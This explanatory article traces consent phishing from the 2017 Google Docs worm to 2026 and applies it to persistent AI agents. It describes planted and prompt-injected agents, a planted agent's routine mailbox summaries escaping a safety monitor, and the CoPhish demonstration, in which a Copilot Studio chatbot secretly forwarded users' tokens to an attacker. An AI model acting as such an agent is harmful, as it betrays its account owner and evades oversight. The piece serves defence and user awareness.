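# What consent phishing teaches about one-click installation of persistent AI agents

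## How apps, extensions and agents get lasting access to an account

Consent phishing is an attack that tricks someone into giving the attacker's software access to their online account. The attacker never learns the password and doesn't need it, because the victim approves the access with one click on a genuine page run by Google, Microsoft or another account provider. The software can then read mail, open files or send messages, within whatever limits the victim approved, and its access can last for months after the victim has forgotten about it. The software used to be an ordinary app, but it can now be an AI agent, a program built on a language model that takes actions in other services and can keep running while nobody is watching.

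Consent phishing works because legitimate software also needs lasting access to accounts. People would soon stop using a calendar app that required a password every morning, so providers built ways for software to stay connected.

### An OAuth approval, step by step

Most of this access uses OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app access to an account without sharing their password. Suppose someone wants a calendar app to show their work meetings beside their private ones. The app's developer has already registered it with the account provider, which issued the app an identifier. The approval then works as follows.

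1. The user presses a "connect" button in the app. The app sends the user's browser to the provider with a request, which contains the app's identifier, the web address to which the browser should return, and the scopes the app wants. A scope is a named permission, such as reading calendar events or sending mail.
2. The provider signs the user in on its own page, with a password and whatever further check the account requires. Someone who is already signed in usually skips this step.
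3. The provider shows a consent screen: the page that names the software asking for access, lists what it wants and offers a button to accept.
4. The user accepts. The provider stores a grant, the record that this person has approved these scopes for this app, and sends the browser back to the app with an authorisation code. The code works once and expires within minutes.
5. The app's server passes the code directly to the provider, along with proof that it is the app that made the request. In exchange it gets an access token, a short-lived credential that the app presents whenever it reads the calendar. An hour or so is a common lifetime.
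6. If the app asked for access while the user is away, the provider also hands over a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the app exchanges for new access tokens.

The authorisation code travels through the user's browser, where other software might intercept it, so the provider accepts it only from an app that can supply the proof. The same precaution has reached AI agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, describes how the community around the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted way of connecting language models to outside tools, settled on OAuth and made one such proof mandatory. These measures protect an honest app from someone who steals its code, but they don't protect a user from a malicious app. In consent phishing, the attacker registered the app, so the code goes to the attacker's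 own server, as the protocol specifies, and every check passes.

Registration may not filter out much either. MCP grew quickly by letting any software register itself and obtain credentials. South calls this a critical flaw because it fills servers with anonymous clients.

A refresh token makes the access last. Each time an access token expires, the app uses the refresh token to get another, and the user sees nothing. Lifetimes differ between providers, and some refresh tokens expire after long disuse, but an app that uses its token regularly can often keep renewing access for as long as the grant remains in place. A Microsoft consent screen covers this in one line about maintaining access to data, listed among the other scopes.

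At work, an administrator can approve an app for everyone in the organisation at once. This is called administrator consent, and it applies across the organisation's tenant, which is its separate area in a cloud identity system such as Microsoft Entra. An attacker who deceives one administrator can therefore gain access to many mailboxes.

### Why a second factor or a new password may not help

Multi-factor authentication adds a phone prompt, a code or a security key to the password to check that the person signing in owns the account. It does not stop consent phishing, because the account's real owner signs in on the provider's real page and then approves the wrong app. Even a security key that works only on the genuine site does not help, because the site is genuine. Often the victim does not have to pass the check, since the browser is still signed in from earlier in the day. Once the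 app has its tokens, it does not need to use the sign-in page again.

Changing the password is the standard advice after ordinary phishing, where the attacker has stolen the password. In consent phishing, the attacker has a refresh token, a separate credential. Some providers cancel some refresh tokens when a password changes (Google has done so for apps with access to Gmail), but the rules vary by provider and kind of app, and a victim can easily change the password and wrongly assume the attacker has lost access. The reliable remedy is to revoke the grant or its tokens so that they no longer work.

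### Browser extensions

A browser extension gets its access from the browser, without going through the account provider. The developer lists the permissions the extension needs in a file inside it, and the browser shows the more serious ones in a prompt at installation. Extensions can request some permissions later, but they get most of their access when the user installs them.

A browser extension with permission to read and change data on all websites can do so on any page the user opens, including a mailbox. It needs no access token because it reads the page after the provider has delivered it to a signed-in browser, and it can press buttons on that page much as the user would. The provider therefore stores no grant, and the extension does not appear in the account's list of connected apps.

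A browser extension can normally act only inside the browser. It stops when the user closes the browser, but the attacker keeps any data the extension has already sent out. That data can include session cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a browser signed in.

### What a persistent agent adds

A persistent agent is an AI agent that keeps its instructions and access and can run again without its user present. To the account provider, it looks a lot like the calendar app. South treats an agent that reaches outside services as another client application, and describes the OAuth consent flow as the main way consumer agents get authority over email, social media and financial data. The paper also notes that an agent's first access token may expire before a long task ends, so agents need to renew their access just as apps do.

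A calendar app does what its developer coded, while an agent follows instructions in ordinary language, so whoever controls those instructions can change what it does by writing a sentence. An agent that sorts invoices on Monday could be searching for contracts on Tuesday under the same grant and scopes, without a new consent screen.

An agent also often has access to several accounts at once through connectors, which link an AI service to another account such as a mailbox. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that Dots, OpenAI's personal agents inside ChatGPT, can reach more than 4,000 apps this way. The combination of apps matters more than the number. Unlike an app with access only to a calendar, an agent with access to files, chat and mail can find a contract, work out from the chat who handles it, and write to that person from the victim's address.

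An agent sometimes uses an account that belongs to someone other than the person running it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* covers agents that staff build and share within an organisation. For each app, the builder chooses whether everyone who runs the agent signs in with their own account or the agent uses a shared connection that requires no sign-in during the run. OpenAI warns that when a builder uses a personal account for the shared connection, other people may be able to read data and take actions as the builder. Agents in the workplace chat service Slack generally have to use shared connections because Slack cannot pause a run while each person signs in, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026).

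An agent also has an approval setting, which determines whether it must ask a person before it takes an action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels. At the first, ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything. At the second, it reads freely but asks before making changes. At the third, it also takes low-risk actions without asking, and at the fourth, it takes every supported action without asking. OpenAI labels the fourth level an elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu, though it may appear for an individual app. Workspace agents need approval by default for actions that change something, but for some apps the builder can switch this to "Never ask".

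An approval setting is a weaker barrier than a scope. The mail provider enforces scopes, so an agent without permission to send mail cannot send any, whatever its instructions. The AI service enforces the approval setting, and the mail provider receives a valid token whether or not a person pressed "allow". Read-only access to a mailbox full of contracts and password-reset messages is also a risk, since reading is much of what an intruder wants.

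A schedule lets an agent run without the user starting it each time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes tasks that repeat daily, weekly or monthly. Other software can also start a workspace agent, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for September 2026 announce automations that begin when something changes in a connected app. Workspace agents can run in the cloud, so unlike an extension, they can keep working after the user shuts the laptop. The approval setting still matters, because an event-triggered task that needs approval waits for the user, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. A scheduled agent that never has to ask for approval continues without the user.

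The last part is memory, which lets an agent use what it learned in one run during later ones. OpenAI keeps a workspace agent's memory separate for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in Slack, so one person's material should not appear in another's session. For the same user or channel, an agent that has found the valuable files does not need to search for them again.

Dots combine these parts in a consumer product, with some restraints. Each has its own cloud computer. When it has no task, Riley reports, it looks for ways to help, using read-only connections. Actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information must pass an automatic review, and a monitoring system can pause or stop the agent. One early tester had forgotten to bill a publication; his agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. Persistent access worked here as its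 designers hoped, which depends on the agent serving the person whose accounts it can access.

### Three decisions in one click

Setting up such an agent involves three separate decisions: installing it, giving it access to accounts, and letting it act unattended. OpenAI's documentation on workplace controls also separates them. Installation settings determine whether a plugin is available, the provider's authorisation determines which external account and permissions it gets, and app permissions determine when ChatGPT asks before acting. Undoing one of these decisions does not undo the others, so a user who tightens an approval setting has not disconnected the app or withdrawn its access.

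In practice a single click often covers more than one of these decisions, and how many depends on the kind of software.

| Software | Installing it | Giving it access | Letting it act unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth app | Often nothing to install | Accepting the consent screen | The same click, if the app gets a refresh token |
| Browser extension | Accepting the browser's prompt | Mostly the same click | The same click, while the browser is open |
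| Persistent agent | Creating or adding the agent | A consent screen for each account, unless a connection already exists | Approval settings and a schedule |

In principle, the agent has the best design of the three because the user makes each decision at a separate step. Existing connections can remove that separation. Someone who has already linked a mailbox to an AI service may see no consent screen when a new agent starts to use that link. In that case, adding the agent also gives it access to the mailbox. Approval prompts can also combine decisions. Some personal ChatGPT accounts show an "Always allow" button on the prompt for a single action, and pressing it also approves supported future actions. OpenAI does not offer that button to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need extra safety review.

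Merging decisions can serve a legitimate purpose. South expects people to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex. South sees a benefit in letting an organisation's central policy replace tool-by-tool approval, partly to spare users that fatigue. But removing a prompt also gives a deceived person one fewer chance to notice that something is wrong.

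### How many people this now concerns

Persistent agents reached the mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta released Muse in the US on September 8. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) likens it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a person's email, calendar or health information on command. Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots had previously required a $100 plan (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

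Probably fewer people have given an agent real authority, such as access to their mailbox, than have opened an account. Still, millions of people are learning that setting up a useful assistant means pressing several approval buttons, and that habit helps an attacker who needs them to press one more.

### Planted agents and misled agents

One of the two ways an agent can end up working for an attacker is by being planted. A planted agent is a persistent agent that runs with a person's or organisation's access but follows instructions that an attacker wrote or controls. The attacker tricks someone into installing it or approving its access, and the agent then works as designed.

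A misled agent starts out legitimate. While doing the job its owner chose it for, it reads an email or web page in which an attacker has hidden instructions. If the model follows them, the agent acts against its owner. This is called prompt injection, and OpenAI lists it among the risks of giving ChatGPT's agent access to websites and apps.

Misled and planted agents need different defences. Developers can keep an agent from being misled by training its model to distrust commands that appear in emails. This training offers little protection against a planted agent, because its instructions arrive through the channel the model is supposed to obey. A safety monitor might still catch a planted agent doing something blatant, but it might miss one that summarises a mailbox every morning, since many owners ask for the same thing. An attack can also combine the two, for instance when injected text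 is saved in an agent's memory and affects every later run. Consent phishing, though, leads to a planted agent, so the defence has to begin with the approval that gives the agent access.

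## Malicious OAuth apps from 2017 to 2023 and the checks they led to

Attackers were planting ordinary OAuth apps in people's accounts years before they could plant AI agents there. Google and Microsoft added checks on who could ask users for access, most of them after a particular attack or scandal. Attackers often found ways around these checks.

### The Google Docs worm

On May 3, 2017, Gmail users began receiving emails in which someone they knew appeared to share a Google Doc. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, followed the link to a genuine Google sign-in page and then a genuine consent screen, where an app called "Google Docs" asked to read, send, delete and manage the user's email and to manage their contacts. An outside developer had registered the app under that name. The SSL Store's *Massive Google Docs OAuth Phishing Attack Spreading via Email* explains that users had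 to click on the app's name to see that it came from an unknown developer with a Gmail address.

Once a user pressed "Allow", the app sent the same invitation to people in their contact list. That made it a worm, a program that spreads from victim to victim without further work by its author. The emails were convincing because each came from someone who had the recipient in their address book.

Google ended the campaign within an hour of detecting it by removing the fake pages and apps and updating Gmail and its other defences (Google, 2017). It also revoked all the access victims had granted, so they did not have to find the app in their settings.

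Google said the campaign affected fewer than 0.1% of its users. According to Gizmodo, the widely reported figure of "over one million" comes from that percentage. Gmail had somewhat more than a billion users at the time, so the percentage implies at most about a million people. In a statement printed by Fortune (2017), Google added that the campaign had used contact information and exposed no other data. The scopes allowed far more, including reading every message in the mailbox, but the app's author used it only to spread.

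VICE reported that a researcher, Andre DeMarre, had described the trick on a public mailing list in October 2011 and said it could be used to make a worm. DeMarre said he warned Google directly in 2012 and proposed checking that an app's name matched the web address of the company behind it. Google paid him a modest bounty but declined to add the check, choosing instead to detect impostors and react to them.

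Google reacted fast to the 2017 worm, but the worm was very conspicuous and reached major media companies, which reported on it at once. A quiet attack on a few chosen mailboxes would not have raised the same alarm. VICE noted that the Russian hacking group APT28 (Fancy Bear) had already used a similar technique.

### Google's checks on names, apps and data handling

Eight days after the worm, Google changed how developers register apps. Its policy already required app names to be unique, and *Updating developer identity guidelines and registration processes to protect users* (Agarwal, 2017) announced tighter enforcement: a developer who chose a misleading name might now get an error message. Google also assessed the risk of new web apps that asked for user data and reviewed some of them manually, which it expected to take three to seven business days. During the review, users saw an error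 page instead of the consent screen. This delayed honest developers, though they could still try out an app with testers they had added by name.

Proofpoint's *Silver lining* describes how researchers at the security company soon got round the name check by using Google's own script-hosting address. They created an app called "Google Docs", and the links to it would have looked less suspicious than the worm's. Google fixed the problem the day after they reported it.

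In July, Google replaced the error page with an "unverified app" warning, which appeared before the consent screen and which users could choose to continue past (Google, 2017). Developers could now test an app without first completing verification, but users could also reach apps that the error page would have blocked. According to The Register's *Google G-Suite spotted erecting stiff member vetting tool* (2017), reaching an unverified app took three clicks and typing the word "continue". That may stop someone who arrives by accident, but an attacker who has already persuaded a victim that a colleague's document is waiting can probably explain away the warning too.

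Google introduced its most expensive check for reasons unrelated to the worm. Wen (2018) announced in *Elevating user trust in our API ecosystem* that any app with access to consumer Gmail accounts would need a review, and that apps storing the data on their own servers would also need a security assessment by an outside firm. Developers would pay $15,000 to $75,000 or more for the assessment, whether or not the app passed. The announcement came three months after a Wall Street Journal report on companies that could read Gmail users' messages through their apps, according to The Register's *Google's stunning plan to avoid apps slurping Gmail inboxes* (2019). These were known companies whose users had approved the access, and the complaint was about how the companies used it.

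Small developers objected. James Ivings, whose company makes an app for unsubscribing from newsletters, told The Register that the fee was far more than the company could afford and might force it to close. Google had approved only two auditing firms, so developers had little room to negotiate. Kyryl Bystriakov, who founded a similar service, welcomed stricter privacy rules but called the audit "overkill".

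The assessors mostly looked for security flaws. Wen (2019), in *Investing in the security of our API ecosystem*, lists some they found, such as pages where an outsider could inject scripts and apps that let signed-in users see more than they should. Fixing such flaws makes it harder to steal data from an honest app. It does little to stop a developer who runs a secure server but intends to misuse the data, although the fee and paperwork would deter an attacker who expects to lose the app within days.

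Other parts of the 2018 policy came closer to controlling what an app could do. Google told developers to ask for narrower scopes, so that an app that only needs to send mail could not also read it. It also planned to show extra warnings for apps that use a mailbox without the user's regular involvement, and to make users renew their consent to such apps periodically. This was an early attempt to treat unattended access as a separate decision. The policy covered only consumer accounts, because Google left workplace accounts to their administrators. Under Google's *Restricted scope verification*, apps that handle the most sensitive data on a server now need the outside assessment every year, and the whole process can take several weeks.

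### Microsoft's 2020 restriction and the verified badge

Consent phishing had meanwhile reached Microsoft's business customers. In January 2020, Krebs on Security, a cybercrime news site, described attacks on Office 365 users that worked much like the Google Docs worm and sidestepped two-factor authentication. Organisations could already stop staff from approving any apps, but Microsoft advised against this "drastic step" because it would cut people off from useful software.

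Simons (2020) explained in *Publisher verification and app consent policies are now generally available* that developers could link an app to a verified account in Microsoft's partner programme to get a blue "verified" badge on the consent screen. Users would no longer be able to approve apps registered after November 8, 2020 if they came from unverified publishers outside their own organisation.

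From the start, the restriction did not cover older apps, or apps that asked only for basic sign-in and the user's profile. It also exempted apps that asked for consent in the tenant where they were registered, so companies did not have to verify their own internal tools. According to Microsoft's *Publisher verification*, the restriction also depends on the organisation having turned on risk-based step-up consent, which sends risky requests to an administrator.

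The badge is free, and Microsoft estimates that a developer who already meets the requirements can get it in minutes. Meeting the requirements is hard for small developers, who need a verified partner account, a work or school account to register the app, and their own domain. On Microsoft's question forum, individual developer mwf (2026) reported in *Can Individual Developer Accounts get the Verification Badge?* that many business users could not connect to an app already on sale in Microsoft's store because it had no badge.

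One administrator commented under Simons's announcement that after he adopted the new policy, staff still needed an administrator's permission to set up the iPhone's mail app, so he had to turn the policy off. Few apps had been verified at that point. About 700 publishers had verified some 1,300 apps by October 2020, whereas Cisco had counted more than 275,000 OAuth apps connected to major cloud services three years earlier.

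### How attackers got verified

Attackers broke into accounts at respectable organisations and created malicious apps there to benefit from those organisations' credibility, as Krebs on Security (2021) reported from research by Proofpoint. An app created this way and aimed at the victim's colleagues falls under the exemption for internal tools. Proofpoint said that 55% of its customers had faced malicious-app attacks at some point, and that attackers had succeeded against about 22% of those. Proofpoint sells protection against such apps, and the figures cover only its own customers, so they may not hold for organisations in general.

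If the hijacked organisation was a verified publisher, the attacker's app also got the badge. Proofpoint's *OiVaVoii* describes a January 2022 campaign in which at least three of five malicious apps came from two verified publishers, probably through hijacked administrator accounts. The apps had ordinary names such as "Upgrade" and "Document", and they asked for permission to read and change mail. Pressing "Cancel" on the consent screen reloaded it. The victims included chief executives and company presidents. Microsoft blocked most of the apps, but the attackers could make new ones while they controlled the publishers' accounts.

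By December 2022, attackers were getting verified themselves. Microsoft's *Threat actor consent phishing campaign abusing the verified publisher process* (2023) reports that they posed as real companies when they enrolled in its partner programme, then added the resulting verified status to their own apps. Proofpoint's *The Dangerous Consequences of Threat Actors Abusing Microsoft’s “Verified Publisher” Status* reports that the apps displayed a publisher name closely resembling an existing company's, while the name Microsoft had verified was slightly different and hidden from users. In Proofpoint's made-up example, the consent screen would show "Acme LLC" while the verified name was "Acme Holdings LLC". The attackers also linked the consent screen to the real company's terms of service. Two of the three apps got their verified badge a day after the attackers created them.

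Two of the three apps were called "Single Sign On (SSO)" and the other "Meeting", and they used an old Zoom icon. They asked to read mail and to keep access while the user was away, and one could also send mail and read calendars. The refresh tokens mostly lasted more than a year. Proofpoint found that the people who had approved the apps were mainly in the UK and included managers and finance and marketing staff. Microsoft confirmed that the attackers had used the apps to copy email. The Record's *Microsoft notifies UK customers affected by hackers abusing ‘verified publisher’ tag* quotes Microsoft as saying that the number of affected customers was limited.

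The campaign lasted about three weeks, from December 6 to December 27, whereas the conspicuous Google Docs worm had lasted an hour or two. Microsoft then disabled the apps and tightened its vetting.

In 2020 Microsoft advised administrators to let staff approve apps from verified publishers without asking anyone. The attackers' fraudulent badges made the consent screen look respectable, and in organisations that followed this advice they also let staff approve the apps without an administrator. After the fraud, Proofpoint recommended that organisations let staff approve an app only if its publisher was verified and it requested no more than low-risk permissions. Microsoft changed its consent defaults in 2025.

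### The campaign with 17,000 apps

The largest campaign of these years did not depend on tricking anyone into approving an app. Microsoft found that one attacker created around 17,000 OAuth apps, which sent more than 927,000 phishing emails between July and November 2023. Some later accounts date the campaign to 2025, but the figures come from a Microsoft report that Office 365 for IT Pros' *Threat Actors Increase Misuse of OAuth Applications* (2023) dates to December 12, 2023.

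The attacker started with more traditional phishing. Emails about shared documents or expiring passwords led to a server that sat between the victim and Microsoft's real sign-in page and relayed traffic between them. When the victim signed in, the server kept a copy of the session cookie. The attacker used the cookie to enter the account, registered apps from inside it, and used them to read mail or send more phishing emails. The attacker also added inbox rules that moved some messages to the junk folder and marked them as read, so that the victims would not notice.

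The apps themselves would have fooled almost nobody, since most were called "oauth" or "App". But an attacker who controls an account can press the accept button without having to trick the owner, and Microsoft saw another group do this to send spam. The apps gave the attackers access that could outlast their control of the account. They were also easy to replace, as 17,000 apps sent 927,000 emails, or about 55 per app.

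A third group in the same report used apps to mine cryptocurrency, which cost its victims between $10,000 and $1.5 million. The spammers sometimes waited months after setting up their apps before using them.

Publisher verification was not designed to stop these attacks, because the attackers worked from inside accounts that their victims' organisations already trusted. A second login factor would have helped more, although it does not protect against consent phishing. Microsoft found that most of the hijacked accounts did not have one, but an attacker with a copied session cookie can get past a second factor that the victim has just used.

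### What verification established

At best, verification established who had published an app. The badge means that Microsoft has confirmed the publisher's organisation is authentic, but Microsoft warns that it does not show whether the app meets industry standards or follows good practice. In December 2022 attackers were verified under a false identity, and the attackers in the OiVaVoii campaign used the identity of a real publisher.

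Verifying a publisher's identity also doesn't show what the publisher will do with the access. In 2017 Unroll.me, a service that tidied people's inboxes, had to apologise after it emerged that it had been selling data from users' email to companies such as Uber. Unroll.me was a known company, so a badge confirming its identity would have been accurate but would not have warned anyone. Google's outside assessment comes closer to examining the app itself, but the app runs on its developer's server, and the developer can change it the day after the assessment ends.

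## Consent phishing in 2025 and 2026, including the Copilot Studio attack

Microsoft's publisher checks did not limit what an app could read once a user had approved it. In July 2025, Microsoft began changing its default settings so that staff could no longer give a third-party app access to all the files and SharePoint sites they could open themselves. They had to ask an administrator instead. (SharePoint is Microsoft's service for an organisation's shared files and internal web pages.) Microsoft (2025) told customers that the rollout would finish by August. The change did not affect organisations that had already blocked user consent, adopted Microsoft's earlier recommendations or written their own rules.

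The new default blocked four scopes, all for files and sites. Staff could still let an app read, change and send their mail, or use their Teams chats, calendars and OneNote notebooks. That was a large omission, because the malicious apps of 2017 and 2022 had requested access to mail.

### CoPhish

In October 2025, researchers at Datadog, a cloud monitoring and security company, demonstrated an attack that used the scopes still open. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) describes how an AI agent could lead people to a malicious app's consent screen.

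The researchers built the agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making chatbots that can carry out tasks. Copilot Studio can put a chatbot on a demonstration website with a genuine Microsoft address, so someone who had learned to check the address before signing in would have found nothing wrong with it. The page looked much like Microsoft's own Copilot assistants, apart from a small icon for Power Platform, the product family that includes Copilot Studio.

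The chatbot asked the user to log in, and its login button led to the consent screen of an OAuth app that the attacker had registered. After the user accepted, a genuine Microsoft service displayed a numeric code, which the user typed into the chat. This step is a normal part of signing in to a Copilot Studio agent. The researchers had altered the agent's sign-in routine, so when the agent received an access token, it sent a copy to the attacker. The user saw no notice of this and could keep chatting.

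The copy went directly from Microsoft's servers to the attacker. The user's computer never contacted the attacker's address, so an employer monitoring staff web traffic would not have seen the theft.

In CoPhish, the attacker used an agent to get the user to grant access to their account. The user never installed the agent or gave it a task, and it could run in the attacker's own tenant. An emailed link to the same consent screen would also have worked, as a similar link did for the Google Docs worm. Copilot Studio gave the attacker a web address that users were likely to trust and a convenient way to forward the token. The grant remains in effect after the token expires, so a user who returned to the chatbot could probably log in again without seeing the consent screen.

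The researchers pointed out that the agent could also use the token itself to act as the user. It would then come close to a planted agent.

SC Media reported CoPhish as a real campaign in *Microsoft Copilot Studio agents exploited in new phishing campaign*, but Datadog described a demonstration with a test account. SC Media also reported that Microsoft had confirmed plans to address the method.

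Organisations could not fully rely on Microsoft's logs to watch for such agents. In a follow-up, Datadog Security Labs reported that Copilot Studio had failed to log certain changes to agents, and that it still did not consistently log two of the four kinds of event Datadog had originally reported. Even complete logs would cover only agents in the organisation's own tenant. If the attacker's agent ran elsewhere, the organisation would have to look for the approval of the app, which Entra records.

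### Internal apps and administrators

Microsoft's 2020 restriction exempted apps registered inside the tenant, and by default any member can register one. An attacker with one hijacked account could therefore register an app there and send the account owner's colleagues a link to a chatbot that asked them to approve the app. In Datadog Security Labs' demonstration, an ordinary user approved an internal app that could read, change and send mail and use OneNote.

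An attacker must already be inside to use this gap, but could then move from a trainee's mailbox to a finance director's. The researchers recommend that organisations stop ordinary users from registering apps.

Administrators were vulnerable even to attackers who had no access to the organisation. Someone with the Application Administrator role, or a similar one, could approve an unverified app from another tenant. The app could request access to files and sites, which the July policy had stopped other staff from granting, and the administrator got no further warning.

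Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies* explains why the limits on ordinary users do not bind administrators. Several consent policies can apply to the same person, and a request is allowed if any one of them permits it. Application administrators have a broader policy, which lets them approve nearly anything. The exception is permissions that let software act without a signed-in user in Microsoft Graph, the interface through which apps reach Microsoft 365 data.

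Microsoft has since allowed more people to give such approvals. *Permission update for the AI Administrator role in Entra ID* (Asböck, 2026) reports that people with the AI Administrator role can now grant administrator consent for apps and agents. An organisation adopting agents may well want its AI staff to approve them, but people in this role expect requests to connect new AI tools, which gives an attacker a plausible reason to write to them.

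### What users can approve now

A few months after restricting apps' access to files, Microsoft announced in *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) that, from late October, third-party apps would need an administrator's approval to use mail, calendars, Teams chats or meetings. Microsoft (2026) then extended this default to contacts and tasks. Topedia Blog's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions*, also by Asböck, lists all 36 scopes that the default now blocks.

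| Rollout | What now needs an administrator's approval | Scopes added |
|---|---|---|
| July to August 2025 | All files and SharePoint sites the user can open | 4 |
| October to November 2025 | Mail (except sending it), calendars, Teams chats and online meetings | 24 |
| June to July 2026 | Contacts, lists of relevant people, and tasks | 8 |

The list omits access to OneNote and permission to send mail. Datadog Security Labs had expected the autumn change to leave only OneNote open, but Microsoft treats sending mail as a separate scope from reading and changing it. An app that can only send mail can still send a colleague a false invoice or another phishing link from the victim's real address, though it cannot search the mailbox for contracts.

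The default also lets users approve some popular mail programs, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird, without an administrator's approval. After the trouble with the iPhone's mail app in 2020, more organisations may keep the new restrictions because of this exemption. *Manage App Consent Policies* (2026), a record of edits to Microsoft's documentation, shows that the exemption was still on by default in late August.

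These changes left existing grants in place, so users could keep using apps they had already approved. A malicious app that had access to a mailbox before the autumn of 2025 kept that access unless someone revoked it. The new limits also did not apply to tenants with their own consent rules.

### Attacks that avoid the third-party consent screen

Limits on third-party apps do not help when the victim signs in to an app or device that the provider already trusts. Device-code phishing and a newer attack called ConsentFix both exploit this, and neither has to show the victim a list of permissions for an unfamiliar app.

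Device codes let people sign in on equipment without a proper keyboard, such as smart TVs and conference-room displays. The device shows a short code, and the user types it into the provider's website on a phone or computer and approves the sign-in. The provider cannot tell whether the person typing the code is in the same room as the device that requested it.

In device-code phishing, the attacker requests a device code and passes it to the victim with a pretext, such as a password that is about to expire. The victim enters the code on the real website and approves the sign-in, and the attacker's software gets the tokens. According to WeLiveSecurity, the security company ESET's news site, the attacker doesn't need a convincing fake page because the victim completes a legitimate sign-in, including the second factor.

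Attackers can also do this by phone. Okta's *Why attackers keep winning with consent phishing* (2025) describes an extortion campaign that began by February 2025 and targeted companies that kept data in Salesforce, a service for managing customer records. Callers posed as technical support and often persuaded staff to authorise an attacker-controlled app called "Salesforce Data Loader". From March, they used device codes. Salesforce later announced that, from the end of September, users could no longer authorise connected apps that their organisation had not installed.

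In February 2026, a criminal service called EvilTokens began selling device-code phishing by subscription. IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) gives the price as $1,500 to start and $500 a month. Subscribers got 44 ready-made email themes and an AI assistant that read a victim's mailbox to work out who in the company could move money. Cisco Talos studied a control panel that shared infrastructure with EvilTokens and found that it also had tools for copying SharePoint files and keeping access to accounts.

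Daniel, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *See No EvilTokens*, report data on more than 8,700 accounts compromised through the service. Their company, SpyCloud, collected the data and worked with Microsoft on the takedown. Microsoft's figure, according to IntelFusions, is more than 12,000 inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. That is little more than one inbox per organisation, so most of them probably lost control of a single account, though one can be enough for invoice fraud if it belongs to the right person.

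Microsoft announced on September 22 in *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) that it and its partners had disrupted the EvilTokens service. *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports two arrests and the seizure of dozens of websites.

Device-code phishing extends beyond this one service. Okta cites a figure from Push Security, a browser security company, that such attacks on Microsoft 365 users have risen fifteenfold since the start of 2026. Okta and Proofpoint also saw signs that some attackers had switched to device codes after using servers that relay a victim's sign-in, the method behind the campaign with 17,000 apps. All three companies sell protection against phishing, but the takedown supports their view that device-code phishing had become popular.

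Push Security also discovered the ConsentFix attack. Jennings (2025) reports in *ConsentFix* that victims arrived through Google Search, mostly at legitimate websites that the attackers had hacked. A fake security check asked for a work email address and continued only if it belonged to a targeted organisation. The check then sent the visitor to a genuine Microsoft sign-in for Azure CLI, a program that administrators use to manage Microsoft cloud services with typed commands. After the sign-in, the URL in the browser's address bar contained an authorisation code, and the fake check asked the visitor to paste that URL into the page.

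That paste gave the attacker the account. A program on someone's own computer, unlike an app on a server, cannot safely keep a secret to prove its identity, so, as Jennings explains, the code alone is enough to get tokens. NVISO's *ConsentFix (a.k.a. AuthCodeFix)* (2026) describes the attack the same way and notes that other apps are vulnerable too.

Azure CLI belongs to Microsoft, so every tenant trusts it by default and the limits on third-party apps do not apply. Jennings adds that administrators cannot delete or block it. A victim who was already signed in only had to choose their account from a menu, so even a phishing-resistant passkey gave no protection. The best warning sign may be a sign-in to Azure CLI by someone outside IT and software development, such as a salesperson, because few of these people have a reason to use it.

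Push says it blocked the attacks it saw before its customers could interact with them. Jennings gives no figure for victims elsewhere, so the evidence shows that criminals used ConsentFix but not how often it worked.

### The FBI's warning about personal accounts

Ordinary consent phishing also continued. On September 1, 2026, the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* warned that attackers had been using it since late 2025 against prominent people, their relatives and their acquaintances. The attackers contacted their targets on a messaging app, posing as government officials, journalists or other public figures, and sent a link to what appeared to be a shared file. In earlier campaigns, they had posed as event organisers who needed to verify a guest's identity.

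The link led to a genuine consent screen for a malicious app, which might be named after a storage or identity-checking service. The pretexts fit the permissions the app requested. For instance, someone who has agreed to read a journalist's draft article may not be surprised when a file-sharing app requests access to files.

Microsoft's new defaults give little protection here. The attackers contacted people through their personal accounts, which an employer's mail filter does not cover and which have no administrator to review the request. The FBI advises people to be wary of unfamiliar contacts, verify the sender's identity independently and authorise only trusted apps. Verifying the sender is the most useful of these steps, because a successful lure makes the app seem trustworthy.

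The FBI says victims have to revoke the app's access in their account's security settings, because changing the password does not end that access. The warning does not include the number of victims.

### Whether administrators should decide

Requiring administrator consent takes the decision away from an employee who is hurrying to open a document or join a meeting. An administrator can look up the publisher, compare the scopes with what the app is supposed to do, and ask the employee where the link came from. The delay also helps, because consent phishing relies on a story that has to hold up for only a minute or so. An administrator who reads the request the next morning may wonder why a shared document needs access to a whole mailbox.

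Some evidence suggests that the stricter defaults make attacks harder. Jennings writes that these defaults have made it increasingly difficult to connect malicious outside apps to business accounts in Microsoft's cloud, and presents ConsentFix as a way around this difficulty. Persuading someone to copy and paste an address is harder than getting them to click "Accept" once.

The restrictions also hinder legitimate work. Topedia Blog's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions* gives the example of Doodle, a scheduling service that asks for access to calendars. After the November 2025 change, new users could no longer add it themselves, while colleagues who already had it were unaffected. Microsoft warned that users would have no way to request approval unless their organisation set up a workflow for it. Some users may then move the work to a personal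 account, which their employer doesn't control.

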